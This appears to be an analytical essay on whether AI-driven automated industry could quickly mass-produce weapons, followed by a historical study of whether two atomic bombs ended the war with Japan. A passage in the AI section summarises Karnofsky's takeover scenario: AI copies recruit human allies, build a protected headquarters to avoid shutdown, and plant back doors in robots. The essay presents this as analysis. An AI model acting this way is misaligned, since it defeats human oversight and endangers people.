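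The reply works better for some delays than for others. Before the First World War, the US Army struggled to keep the specialists it had trained because it paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. An army could instead copy an AI engineer as many times as its computers allowed. Better management of existing factories could also help. Output per worker in German munitions plants fell by about a quarter between 1939 and 1941 and then more than doubled by 1944, which Harrison attributes partly to recovery from inefficiency and partly to rationalised production. A superintelligence might find similar gains much sooner, but doubling output per worker would be far from enough to turn a few prototypes into tens of thousands of weapons.

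Other delays had little to do with a shortage of expertise. The admirals who resisted radio understood well enough what it did. The first Panthers were late because the factory lacked machine tools, and the Kharkov plant stopped production while trains carried its equipment across the country. AI researchers working a hundred times faster than people would still have to wait for steel, tools and transport, unless machines also took over the physical work. Someone would first have to build those machines in large numbers.

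## The view that automated industry would supply the numbers quickly

People who hold this view accept most of that history, but they expect a short ramp-up because AI-run machines could build both the factories and more machines like themselves. The result would be an *industrial explosion*, in which physical production grows very fast once machines can reproduce the industry that made them.

A shortage of workers is the main reason nothing like this has happened before. A country can double its machine tools much faster than its machinists, so extra machines soon stand idle. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, whereas automating research alone might not. If they are right, robots that build robots would raise growth more than many new inventions would.

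### From directed workers to tiny machines

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They call the piece a rough research note and warn that they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

At first, people would still do the physical work, directed by AI. Workers might wear cameras and microphones and receive advice in real time, while the AI used what it observed to reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three estimated gains: a factor of about 2 from bringing average workers closer to the best, about 3 from running every firm as well as the top firms, and about 2 from office workers moving into manual jobs. This gives 12, which they round to 10. A forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* adds that output could rise this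 much within a few years.

The multiplication probably counts some gains twice, since top firms are productive partly because they employ good workers. It also treats labour as the only thing in short supply. Building ten times as many tanks takes roughly ten times as much steel and electricity, however well the AI directs the workers.

Robots would then replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar expect a large set of factories in which machines make parts for other machines, so that the industry as a whole can reproduce itself without any single robot having to build a copy of itself. They estimate that the number of robots and other machines might at first take about a year to double.

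Finally, the machines would shrink, because small things reproduce faster. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar treat a doubling time of days or weeks as the upper limit on speed. But rats live on food made by other organisms, and they build no machinery. The biological examples show how fast matter can copy itself, but not whether anything that copies itself so fast could also produce steel or drones.

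The note's check on this limit extends the falling cost of robots from fewer than 100,000 humanoids to 100 trillion. The check adds little support because it is a billionfold extrapolation and the resulting doubling times range from a few days to less than a second.

### Where the one-year figure comes from

The automated factories are the important stage for weapons needed in large numbers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the factories' doubling time in two ways, assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour.

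One calculation compares the value of what factories produce with the value of the factories. If a $1 billion plant makes $1 billion of new equipment a year, the stock of equipment can double in a year. The note says that US manufacturing produced $2.6 billion of value in 2022 with $5.4 billion of physical capital. Both figures must be in trillions, since *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), a technical post by the researcher Damon Binder, puts all private equipment and structures in the United States at about $27 trillion. The slip does not affect the result, because only the ratio matters: 5.4 / 2.6 gives about two years. (The note's summary table also prints the formula upside down, though the worked examples are correct.)

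Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year figure. It may be too short, because complex factories often take more than a year to build and the calculation ignores wages. But automated plants could run day and night, and better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a further factor of two to four, which brings their estimate to a year or less.

The other calculation estimates how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot works three times the hours and is twice as productive, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. A $100,000 robot would therefore pay for itself in five months. (Binder gets six weeks from a similar calculation, mainly because he assumes a $30,000 robot.) But the number of robots can't double in five months unless their factories are also built within weeks. Allowing for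 construction time raises the estimated doubling time to one to two years. Davidson and Hadshar then assume that AI could do the human mental work that makes up half of a robot's cost, which brings the estimate back to about one year.

Both calculations therefore reach one year only by at least halving their estimates to account for AI. Without that step, one gives about two years and the other gives one to two. The note is also inconsistent, since the estimate is about one year in its main text but "a few years" at the end of its appendix. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years while demand was strong, so two years has some precedent. However, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

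### Binder's calculation for 402 industries

The factory comparison covers only manufacturing, but factories also need mines, power stations and transport. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes the whole supply chain. Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it holds. The most recent tables cover 2017.

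A one-industry economy shows how the method works. Suppose that each dollar of yearly output uses up *a* dollars of materials and *d* dollars of worn-out equipment, and requires *k* dollars of equipment in place. If the owners reinvest everything left over, output grows at the rate

g = (1 − a − d) / k

With a = 0.5, d = 0.1 and k = 0.6, the growth rate g is 0.67 a year. The doubling time is 0.69 / g, or just over 12 months. For 402 industries, a, d and k become tables, and a method worked out by the mathematician John von Neumann finds the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together without any running short.

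Binder finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 American methods could double its output about once a year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly because new factories would have nobody to staff them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

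He assumes no new technology beyond the AI and robots needed to replace workers. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* he lets production methods change to suit robots, and his central estimate falls to between four and eight months.

This view depends on AI being able to do physical work. Binder argues that a system capable of every remote job could also operate a robot, and that hardware is not the obstacle, because people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. This argument directly addresses Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's point about slow progress in robotics. Still, the AI would have to control the robot skillfully. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who share Binder's general outlook, compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person.

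### Why the first doubling takes longest

An economy can double every year only if it already consists mostly of the industries that such growth requires. Today's American economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models the shift to that mix of industries, assuming that labour is fully automated at the start and that people's consumption stays at its current level.

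Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Energy is the slowest essential sector to grow because it is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. At today's operating hours, the first doubling of energy output takes 4.3 years, the second 1.9 and the third 1.5. Running every plant around the clock cuts the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays raise it to about four.

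These results are hard to reconcile with a tenfold rise in output within a few years under AI-directed human labour. In Binder's model, energy output takes almost five years to increase eightfold, even with robots doing all the work and plants never closing. Human workers directed by AI would probably take longer, unless they also learned to use much less energy per product.

Binder's timetable begins when AI can replace all human labour and investors are ready to act on it. If investors start slowly, that would add time. But if companies have already built many robots and automated plants by then, the economy will need less rebuilding.

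A state could build many more weapons without first doubling its economy, because weapons usually make up a small part of output and machinery is one of the quickest things to expand. Its arsenal might grow several times over while its electricity supply barely rose, provided that other users gave up some of their power and steel.

### From a thousand robots to a million

Suppose a builder has 1,000 robots and wants about a million. That takes ten doublings, since 2^10 = 1,024. If the number of robots doubles every year, reaching a million takes ten years.

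The builder would probably get faster with practice. From studies of other industries, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. For the economy as a whole, the figure is three doublings. At that rate, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the next three take three months each, and the last takes about six weeks. The total is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.125, or about 5.4 years.

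| Doublings before the doubling time halves | Total if the first doubling takes one year | Total if it takes two years |
|---|---|---|
| It never halves | 10 years | 20 years |
| 5 | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| 3 | 5.4 years | 10.8 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 4 years |

The range includes both the two years the T-34 took and a delay long enough for the leader's advantage to disappear. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that nobody has reliable data on how quickly robots get cheaper as more are made.

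The starting number matters just as much. A builder with 100,000 robots reaches a million in 3.3 doublings, or a little over three years even with no learning. Ordinary factories with human workers could supply those first 100,000. Yearly T-34 production doubled more than six times between 1940 and 1942, faster than once every four months, because existing plants and workers switched to making the tank. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that companies could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030, on aggressive assumptions about demand. Self-replication may therefore contribute little to the first million robots. It would matter more later, when human labour could no longer keep up.

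### How much a two-year lead is worth

Binder writes that "a two-year head start in a doubling economy means four times the production". The factor of four comes from two yearly doublings, and it assumes that both countries start with the same industry and grow at the same constant rate.

The gap would be smaller during the slow early years. In Binder's transition model, at today's operating hours, the leader takes 6.2 years to quadruple its energy output. By then, a rival two years behind has roughly doubled its output, so the leader produces about twice as much.

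If learning shortens the doubling time, the gap can become very large. In the table's 5.4-year case, a rival that started two years later has about 13,500 robots when the leader reaches a million, which puts the leader ahead by 76 to one. This assumes that the rival gains nothing from the leader's experience. In practice it could buy the robots, copy them or steal the designs, so the true gap would probably be much smaller.

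A bigger industrial base could also make up for a late start. If the rival began with twice the leader's industry, Binder's four-to-one ratio would shrink to two to one. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state might lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race. When a reader asked Binder about China, he said he had found no reliable data but would expect somewhat faster growth there because its economy is more labour-intensive.

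Even a four-to-one advantage in output is not necessarily decisive. By Harrison's count, Soviet factories built four times as many armoured vehicles as German ones in 1942, yet the war in Europe lasted until 1945. A nuclear power with a quarter of the leader's output would still be able to retaliate against a nuclear attack. But Davidson and MacAskill suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could bring a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. In that case, the larger economy would win partly through better weapons, and the number it could build would matter less.

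### Delays, scarce parts and stubborn tasks

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews nine arguments against very fast growth, including those based on regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation. The same arguments apply to Binder's model, and he answers most of them.

Construction delays are the easiest to measure. The steel and machinery in a factory produce nothing while it is being built, which is a large loss when the rest of the economy doubles every year. But builders commit materials gradually, so the average delay is about half the construction time. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* still gives a doubling time of 1.2 years, or nine months if plants never stop, after including delays, costlier mining and the cost of replacing workers.

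Those results assume fast construction. Binder cites Tesla's Shanghai factory, which he says took 168 days, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives ten months for the same plant. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the usual lead time for power stations and high-tech factories at one to three years, even without permit delays. In their example, an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years, and three-quarters of the factories are doing so at any one time, so the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years. They also expect a gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

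Industry-wide averages can obscure a shortage of one kind of machine. Readers of Binder's technical post asked about semiconductors, and one asked specifically about EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits on chips. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital a growing economy needs, and that more production lines can compensate for long lead times. But he conceded that he had not studied the question in detail and that a larger sector might contain a hidden bottleneck. This gap in the analysis is serious, because a shortage of one kind of machine tool was enough to delay the Panther.

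Raw materials seem to be less of a problem. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth. Cheap oil would run out once the economy was several times larger. At today's costs, an economy that also gave up coal and gas would take closer to two years than one to double.

Some tasks may be impossible to automate. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, everyone freed from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. The arithmetic is right, but it depends on workers being interchangeable. If the remaining task is maintaining lithography machines, a shortage of specialists could limit production for years, because there are only a few thousand of them and former lorry drivers can't quickly learn the work.

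The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* raises a more basic objection to the simple growth model behind the projections of theorists such as Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu. It expects AI to speed up change a great deal, but its growth forecast is orders of magnitude lower than theirs. Unlike such models, Binder's tables don't treat all machinery as one quantity, but he keeps the models' central assumption that once machines do the work, output can rise in proportion to the number of machines.

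Binder's August article has drawn little criticism so far. In September 2026, Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the EA Forum. He commented that Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion is possible but showed "very little about its likelihood". That seems fair, since the tables give an upper limit on how fast an economy run for growth could expand, and whether anyone would run one that way is a political matter.

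### Regulation

Binder's answer to the political question is competition. If one American state bans the robots, the factories move to a neighboring one, and if the United States gives them up, China gains the larger industrial base. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that a country that waived permits and grew as fast as possible would soon have most of the world's industry. Both arguments give good reason to doubt that national rules could stop an industrial explosion for long. An agreement among the few states that can make advanced chips might work better, but Binder points out that its members would have to keep the robots and AI systems from everyone else.

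He also thinks slow adoption would only postpone the explosion, and calls a few years' delay "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty over whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for a forecast of living standards, but in a contest between states, the importance of a delay depends on which side it slows. If regulation slows both sides equally, the leader keeps its lead, but two years of hearings and permits in the leading country alone would erase a two-year lead.

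### Copies of an AI, and a build-up that others can see

In a 2022 essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky argued that copying software could supply large numbers without any factories. He assumed that someone would build a human-level AI around 2036 and took his cost estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Because training such a system would require far more computation than running it, the computers used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

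The estimate depends on the ratio between those two costs, so it falls if a capable AI needs a lot of computation for each task. The copies also have no bodies, though Karnofsky replies that they could earn money, recruit human allies and operate robots and military equipment remotely. Some of these methods still require machines that somebody has to manufacture, and until those machines are built, the copies depend on equipment that people run.

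Karnofsky also noted that if it became obvious that AIs were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers stood. He suggested that the AIs would need a protected "headquarters", perhaps on land that human allies legally owned, where they could build up until they could deter an attack. He expected some warning signs but doubted that people would act on them in time, since civil wars often break out quickly despite earlier signs of trouble.

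An industrial explosion is much harder to hide than servers in a rented building. Doubling a country's electricity supply means building power stations, and factories that turn out a million robots need ore, roads and freight. A rival could observe much of this by satellite but might not know what the factories were for, because the same machines can make houses or weapons. Karnofsky imagines people unwittingly helping to manufacture robots with back doors that let the AIs take control later.

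Waiting is dangerous for a rival because most of the robots are built near the end. In the 5.4-year case, the builder has only 8,000 robots after three years and 64,000 after four and a half, then reaches a million in less than 11 months. A rival that responds to the first automated plants has years to build its own, negotiate, or sabotage the builder's. If it waits until a large robot force appears, it has only months, and by then the builder may be able to defend its factories.

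## Whether two atomic bombs ended the war with Japan

An industrial explosion is still a forecast, but a few new devices seem to have ended a war before. American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and on Nagasaki three days later, and Japan surrendered within a week of the second attack. This supports the few-devices view only if the bombs caused the surrender, and historians disagree about whether they did.

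### From 6 to 15 August 1945

By that summer Japan was losing badly. American firebombing had burned more than 60 cities, and a blockade by submarines and mines was cutting off food and raw materials. On 26 July the Allies demanded surrender in the Potsdam Proclamation. Japan's leaders put off their answer because they hoped the Soviet Union, which was still neutral, would mediate a better peace.

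*The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* (Hasegawa, 2007) uses diaries, memoirs and postwar interrogations to reconstruct what followed. At a cabinet meeting on 7 August, the army minister, General Anami, dismissed the American announcement of an atomic bomb as propaganda, and the ministers agreed to wait for a report from investigators. The same day, the foreign minister, Togo, cabled his ambassador in Moscow to press again for an answer about mediation. On 8 August a leading physicist reported from Hiroshima that the weapon was atomic. The prime minister, Suzuki, then called a meeting of the Supreme War Council for the following morning.

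Soviet forces attacked Japanese-held Manchuria before the Council met. Tokyo learned of the Soviet declaration of war from a news agency at about four in the morning on 9 August. Later that morning, the Council was already arguing about surrender when it learned that a second bomb had hit Nagasaki.

The Council's six members split three to three. Suzuki, Togo and the navy minister, Yonai, would accept the Potsdam terms if Japan could keep its emperor. Anami and the chiefs of staff of the army and navy, Umezu and Toyoda, also insisted that Japan not be occupied and that it control its own disarmament and war crimes trials. According to the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *Japan's Struggle to End the War* (1946), the Council worked by general agreement, so changing one member's mind would not have broken the deadlock.

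Suzuki brought in Emperor Hirohito, who sided with him that night. On 10 August, Japan offered to surrender if the emperor kept his position. The United States rejected the condition, the quarrel resumed, and Hirohito intervened again on 14 August. He announced the surrender by radio the next day.

The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey found that the Council's differences over the Potsdam terms were exactly the same after 9 August as before Hiroshima. If so, two atomic bombs and the Soviet invasion had not won over any of the three hardliners. The bombs and the invasion had their effect through the emperor and the men around him.

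### The planners expected to need more

The Americans preparing the attacks did not expect two bombs to be enough, and most of them expected to invade as well. Soon after the first test on 16 July, General Leslie Groves, the military head of the Manhattan Project, told its scientific director, Robert Oppenheimer, that a third bomb would probably be necessary and perhaps a fourth (Wellerstein 2020, *Did the U.S. plan to drop more than two atomic bombs*). Under the order sent to the air force on 25 July, commanders were to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready, with no limit on the number.

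Groves first set out a matching production schedule on 24 July in his *Plan of Operations* (1945). Six days later he gave a fuller one in a memo to the Army's Chief of Staff, George Marshall, now online as *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*. On 13 August one of his assistants, Colonel L. E. Seeman, gave figures by telephone to General John Hull, who was helping to plan the invasion. *The Third Shot and Beyond (1945)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reproduces much of their conversation.

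| Bombs ready, not counting the first two | Groves, 24 July | Groves, 30 July | Seeman, 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| September | about 3 | 3 or 4 | 2, perhaps 3 |
| October | no figure | 3 or 4 | perhaps 3 |
| November | no figure | at least 5 | no figure |
| December | perhaps 7 | 7 | no figure |

The schedules agree fairly well. Seeman's total was at most seven more bombs by the end of October, assuming he included the one then waiting in New Mexico, and Groves's memo of 30 July implies seven to nine. Both figures were plans, and production fell after the surrender and did not recover until about 1948.

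Groves first expected the third bomb on 24 August. In a memo on 10 August, he told Marshall that his staff had gained four days in manufacture. He expected the last parts to leave New Mexico on 12 or 13 August and the bomb to be ready for the first good weather after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to use the bomb without the president's express authority, because Truman had just stopped the atomic bombing.

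The parts then stayed where they were. According to the George C. Marshall Foundation's *Not to Be Released ... Without Express Authority from the President* (2023), Groves and Marshall had agreed to hold them until noon on 13 August, and Groves kept holding them after that on his own responsibility. His memo allowed about five days between shipment and readiness, so each day's wait delayed the bomb by a day. Shipment on 14 August would have made it ready around the 19th, the date after which Hasegawa expects a third attack. Wellerstein's 2012 post gives 23 August, which is closer to the original schedule.

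Truman came close to ordering an atomic bomb dropped on Tokyo. On the afternoon of 14 August, shortly before he learned of Japan's surrender, he told the British ambassador that he now had no alternative.

Meanwhile, Hull told Seeman that the Japanese would make up their minds within ten days, so the next bomb would come too late to influence them. He had begun to wonder whether to save the bombs instead and use several within a short time on targets that would help an invasion. One bomb might destroy a division of troops behind a landing beach two or three days before the Americans came ashore.

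Seeman was doubtful because he was not sure a bomber could hit within 500 feet of a chosen point, American troops would have to stay about six miles away, and any bomb might be a dud. Marshall was considering the same plan, which Wellerstein says might have involved about a dozen bombs. That matches Seeman's figure of seven by the end of October plus the five Groves expected in November.

This evidence doesn't prove that two bombs were too few, since the planners could only guess how Japan's cabinet would react. But nobody had calculated that two would be enough, and more were planned when Japan surrendered.

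The United States also had ways to get more bombs, each with a drawback. The Hiroshima bomb was a gun-type weapon, which fired one piece of uranium into another. The Nagasaki bomb was an implosion weapon, which used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium and needed much less material. In a comment under his 2012 post, Wellerstein writes that Oppenheimer had suggested using the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb to make eight implosion bombs instead. Groves refused because the change would have caused a delay.

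Groves warned that making plutonium faster would also make the reactors produce more of an unwanted isotope, which could set a bomb off too early and weaken the explosion. In the formula N = T / (p × k), making more bombs this way might have lowered p.

### The same damage from ordinary bombers

The Survey estimated that it would have taken 220 B-29 bombers with ordinary bombs to cause the damage and casualties at Hiroshima, and 125 to cause those at Nagasaki. Its separate report, *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, gives 210 and 120. Both reports give the same tonnage, 2,100 tons for Hiroshima and 1,200 for Nagasaki, so the difference comes from the load assumed for each plane.

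Both estimates assume nearly ten tons per plane. In the fire raid on Tokyo in March 1945, planes carried about six tons on average. At that load, it would have taken 350 planes to match Hiroshima and 200 to match Nagasaki. Even 350 is below Brodie's estimate of at least 500 sorties for Hiroshima.

| | Hiroshima | Nagasaki | Tokyo, 9 March 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planes carrying bombs | 1 | 1 | 279 |
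| Bomb load | 1 atomic bomb | 1 atomic bomb | 1,667 tons |
| Residents per square mile | 35,000 | 65,000 | 130,000 |
| Square miles destroyed | 4.7 | 1.8 | 15.8 |
| Killed and missing | 70,000–80,000 | 35,000–40,000 | 83,600 |
| Deaths per square mile destroyed | 15,000 | 20,000 | 5,300 |

By these figures, the Tokyo raid destroyed more than twice as much area as the two atomic attacks combined and killed at least as many people as the Hiroshima bomb. Neither that raid nor the burning of some 60 other cities made Japan surrender, so physical destruction alone can't explain why the war ended in August.

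The atomic bombs also added little to the total bombing of Japan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Bombers Defeated Japan* (2011) reports that B-29s dropped 43,000 tons in July 1945, so both atomic attacks together were equivalent to less than two and a half days of bombing. Planners expected 115,000 tons in September. The Survey's engineers equated one fully effective bomb of the Nagasaki type with 2,700 tons, so the three or four atomic bombs due that month would have added less than a tenth to the destruction.

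The Hiroshima bomb did not do much harm to industry either. The large plants on the edge of the city made 74% of its industrial output, and the Survey judged that they could have been working almost normally within 30 days. Trains were running through the city again after two days.

The atomic bombs killed unusually many people for the area they destroyed. An average raid in the campaign against Japanese cities flattened 1.8 square miles, as much as the Nagasaki bomb did, but killed about 1,850 people, roughly a twentieth as many. Surprise probably accounts for part of the difference. In Hiroshima the authorities had sounded the all-clear because they saw so few planes, and in Nagasaki only about 400 people were in tunnels that could have held roughly 100,000. Nearly all of them survived, even those almost directly under the explosion. Later bombs might have killed far fewer people once the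 Japanese learned to take shelter from a single aircraft.

Suitable targets were running out as well. In a comment under Wellerstein's post, Ward Wilson, a critic of nuclear strategy, counts nine cities of more than 100,000 people that were still unbombed after Nagasaki. Three were out of range on the northern island of Hokkaido, and the American Secretary of War had ruled out Kyoto. That left five cities for as many as seven bombs by the end of October. General Carl Spaatz, the air commander in the Pacific, wanted to drop the next bomb on Tokyo, much of which was already in ruins, because he cared more about its effect on officials than about destruction.

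Spaatz's choice suggests that a third bomb was meant to help persuade Japan's leaders to stop fighting. The Allies had to persuade them because Japan could still resist an invasion. It had at least two million troops and 9,000 aircraft in the home islands when it surrendered.

The bomb's novelty may have made surrender easier. Sakomizu, the cabinet's chief secretary, told the Survey's interviewers that nobody had to blame the military or the factories, "just the atomic bomb. It was a good excuse." Yonai, the navy minister, told a colleague on 12 August that the bombs and the Soviet attack were "in a way a godsend". He had wanted peace because he feared unrest at home, and they let the government end the war without admitting that fear. Hundreds of ordinary bombers could match the damage at Hiroshima, but another fire raid would not have given the government a new excuse. One atomic bomb might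 have been enough to provide it.

### The bomb or the Soviet invasion

The historians Sadao Asada and Richard Frank argue that Hiroshima did more than the Soviet attack to bring about the surrender. Asada emphasizes the shock of the bomb, which struck the homeland without warning. The Soviet attack fell on Manchuria, and the army had considered such an attack possible. Both historians point out that the emperor told Togo on 8 August, before the Soviet attack, that the new weapon made it less and less possible to continue the war. In his broadcast a week later, the emperor blamed a "most cruel bomb" and did not mention the Soviet attack.

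Frank also argues from the Japanese army's strategy, which was to inflict such heavy losses on an American landing that Washington would offer better terms. The army had already written off Manchuria, so the Soviet attack did not ruin this plan, but the bomb did if it meant that the Americans no longer had to land. Suzuki gave this explanation in December 1945. Army planners, however, reported that they had still expected an invasion, and the Americans did still intend one.

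Hasegawa replies that the bomb did not lead anyone in Tokyo to change course. The day after Hiroshima, Togo was still waiting for Moscow to answer his request for mediation. The Council did not meet until three days after the bombing, within hours of learning that the Soviets had invaded Manchuria. Soviet entry into the war ended the hope of mediation, so the government had to decide for the first time whether to accept the Potsdam terms.

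The Soviet attack also gave Japan's leaders a reason to hurry. On 13 August Suzuki refused to delay surrender because he expected the Soviet Union to take Hokkaido as well as Manchuria and Korea, and he wanted to settle while Japan could still deal with the United States. In *The Winning Weapon?*, Wilson argues that Japan's plans for diplomacy and for battle could both still have worked after Hiroshima, but that neither could after the Soviet attack.

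The three-day delay is weaker support for Hasegawa's argument than it seems. The government received confirmation that the bomb was atomic only on 8 August. Suzuki responded that day, before anyone in Tokyo knew about the Soviet invasion, by calling a meeting for the next morning. Hasegawa answers that the Council needed a new summons after the Soviet attack and that the speed of this summons shows how urgent the situation had become. But Suzuki's earlier call suggests that the bomb had started to have an effect. Togo's telegram to Moscow is better evidence for Hasegawa, though it too dates from before the confirmation.

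The later testimony is hard to use. On 17 August the emperor told his soldiers and sailors that Soviet entry was a reason to stop fighting, and this time he didn't mention the bomb. He may have chosen each explanation to suit his audience. Admiral Toyoda later told American interrogators that the Soviet attack had done more than the bomb to hasten the surrender, yet on 9 August he was one of the three men holding out for further conditions. General Kawabe, the army's deputy chief of staff, told an interrogator that the Soviet attack was the greater shock, but that the two events had come so close together that he couldn't say which had been more decisive.

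The political scientist Robert Pape argues in "Why Japan Surrendered" (1993) that governments give in when they can no longer carry out their military strategy, not when their civilians suffer. In his account, the blockade had crippled the forces that were supposed to repel an invasion, and the collapse in Manchuria suggested that the army at home would do no better. The atomic bombs mainly threatened civilians, and Japan's leaders were prepared to lose millions of them.

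Hasegawa agrees with Pape about the leaders' indifference but not about Manchuria. He thinks the Soviet declaration of war had its effect by destroying Japan's diplomatic plan, before anyone in Tokyo knew how the fighting was going. The timing of the first imperial conference supports him, since it met on 9 August, within a day of the Soviet attack. Pape's explanation could still apply to the final decision on 14 August.

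Neither explanation attributes the outcome to a few devices alone. *Learning from Truman's Decision* puts the Soviet force in the Far East at 1.5 million soldiers. Even if that force's main effect was diplomatic, Japan's leaders feared the Soviet Union because its army was large enough to take Korea and perhaps part of Japan.

The Survey went further than any of these writers. It concluded that Japan would have surrendered even without the atomic bombs, Soviet entry into the war or a planned invasion, certainly by 31 December and in all probability by 1 November. On that view, the bombs and the Soviet attack together hastened the surrender by about 11 weeks, or four and a half months at most.

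The historian Barton Bernstein has shown that the Survey's own interviews do not support this conclusion, and Hasegawa accepts his criticism. Air & Space Forces Magazine also points out that the Survey assumed a huge increase in ordinary bombing. Its forecast therefore describes a surrender brought about by mass bombing, with more than twice July's tonnage falling every month.

Bernstein thinks that even without the atomic bomb, Soviet entry, blockade and conventional bombing would probably have made Japan surrender before November. Asada thinks Japan might not have. Hasegawa agrees with Bernstein, and also thinks that with the two bombs but no Soviet attack, Japan would most likely have kept fighting while it waited for Moscow. He says he can't tell how many more bombs would then have been needed, or whether even all seven due by November would have been enough.

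Whether the bombs were decisive depends on what "decisive" means. It is hard to argue that two bombs were sufficient alone, because Japan had already lost its allies, most of its shipping and many of its cities. They may have been necessary for a surrender in August, which is roughly what Asada and Frank believe. If Hasegawa and Bernstein are right, the bombs were probably not necessary for a surrender before November, although they may have hastened it. The bombings and the Soviet entry into the war all came within three days, so historians cannot determine from the evidence how much each contributed.

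### What Japan's leaders believed about the next bomb

Schelling thought the bombs worked through "the promise of more". If so, the number of further bombs Japan's leaders expected should have mattered a great deal. On 9 August the United States had no further bomb ready to drop and could have had one about nine days later.

Some Japanese military leaders guessed that the United States had few atomic bombs. Kawabe, who knew something about atomic physics, believed that even the Americans could not produce many. Toyoda doubted that they could attack "at frequent intervals", because radioactive material was hard to obtain and he expected international opposition. Both men were right that the stock was small, but Toyoda probably underestimated the production rate. Three bombs a month would have allowed an attack about every ten days.

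Anami made the opposite mistake when he told his colleagues after Nagasaki that the United States might have more than 100 atomic bombs and that Tokyo might be the next target. The claim apparently came from Marcus McDilda, a captured American fighter pilot who knew nothing about the bomb and invented an answer under interrogation. The Evening Star's *Captured pilot's story* (1946), which wrongly describes him as a B-29 pilot, reports the Survey's finding that his story started a rumour of an attack on Tokyo on 12 August and helped the Japanese make up their minds.

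Anami was prepared to believe that 100 more bombs might be coming, but he still wanted to fight. Hasegawa finds no sign that the number changed either side's position. This fits poorly with a simple theory of coercion, in which a country should surrender sooner if it believes its enemy has more bombs.

However, the threat of more bombs could help end the war without persuading Anami. According to the Survey, Suzuki used the fear of further atomic attacks to bring the emperor into the discussion, and the emperor then overruled the hardliners. In his radio address on 15 August, Suzuki said the enemy would clearly continue to use the bomb. The prospect of more bombs could therefore have mattered a great deal to the men who already wanted peace, even if it did not move the others. It may have made little difference to the men who wanted peace whether they expected five more bombs or 100.

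American threats of more atomic attacks were also fairly credible. The second attack showed that the United States had more than one bomb, and its factories were already making the material for others. A state that had used its only two bombs could have made the same threat, but a few weeks without another attack would have exposed the bluff.

### The factories behind two bombs

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion by the end of the war and employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. Wellerstein describes hundreds of sites across the United States and a few abroad. Almost all the money and labour went into making the uranium and plutonium rather than designing the bombs. Enormous plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the rare form of uranium that a bomb requires, and three reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, produced plutonium.

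Delivering the atomic bombs required a second industrial effort, the B-29 fleet, which cost about $3 billion to design and build, more than the Manhattan Project. As the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II* points out, a B-29 from the Mariana Islands delivered the atomic bomb in much the same way as hundreds of thousands of other bombs. The atomic missions flew from Tinian, which American forces had captured in the summer of 1944 and turned into the largest air base of the war. Other B-29s flew over the targets each day to report on the weather.

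Even with all this support, bad luck with a single bomb mattered a lot because the arsenal was so small. On 9 August the crew carrying the second of the two atomic bombs used in the war spent 45 minutes looking for Kokura, their first-choice target, through cloud or smoke before giving up and flying to Nagasaki. Hills there shielded much of the city, and the Survey's engineers estimated that the same bomb would have damaged about five times the area on a large, open target.

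Most of the production ramp-up for the atomic bomb took place before there was a prototype. Roosevelt authorised the project in late 1942, and engineers built the plants before anyone knew whether a bomb would work. The ramp-up looks very short if it is measured from the first working device. Only 24 days passed between the test in New Mexico and the attack on Nagasaki, compared with about two years for mass production of the T-34.

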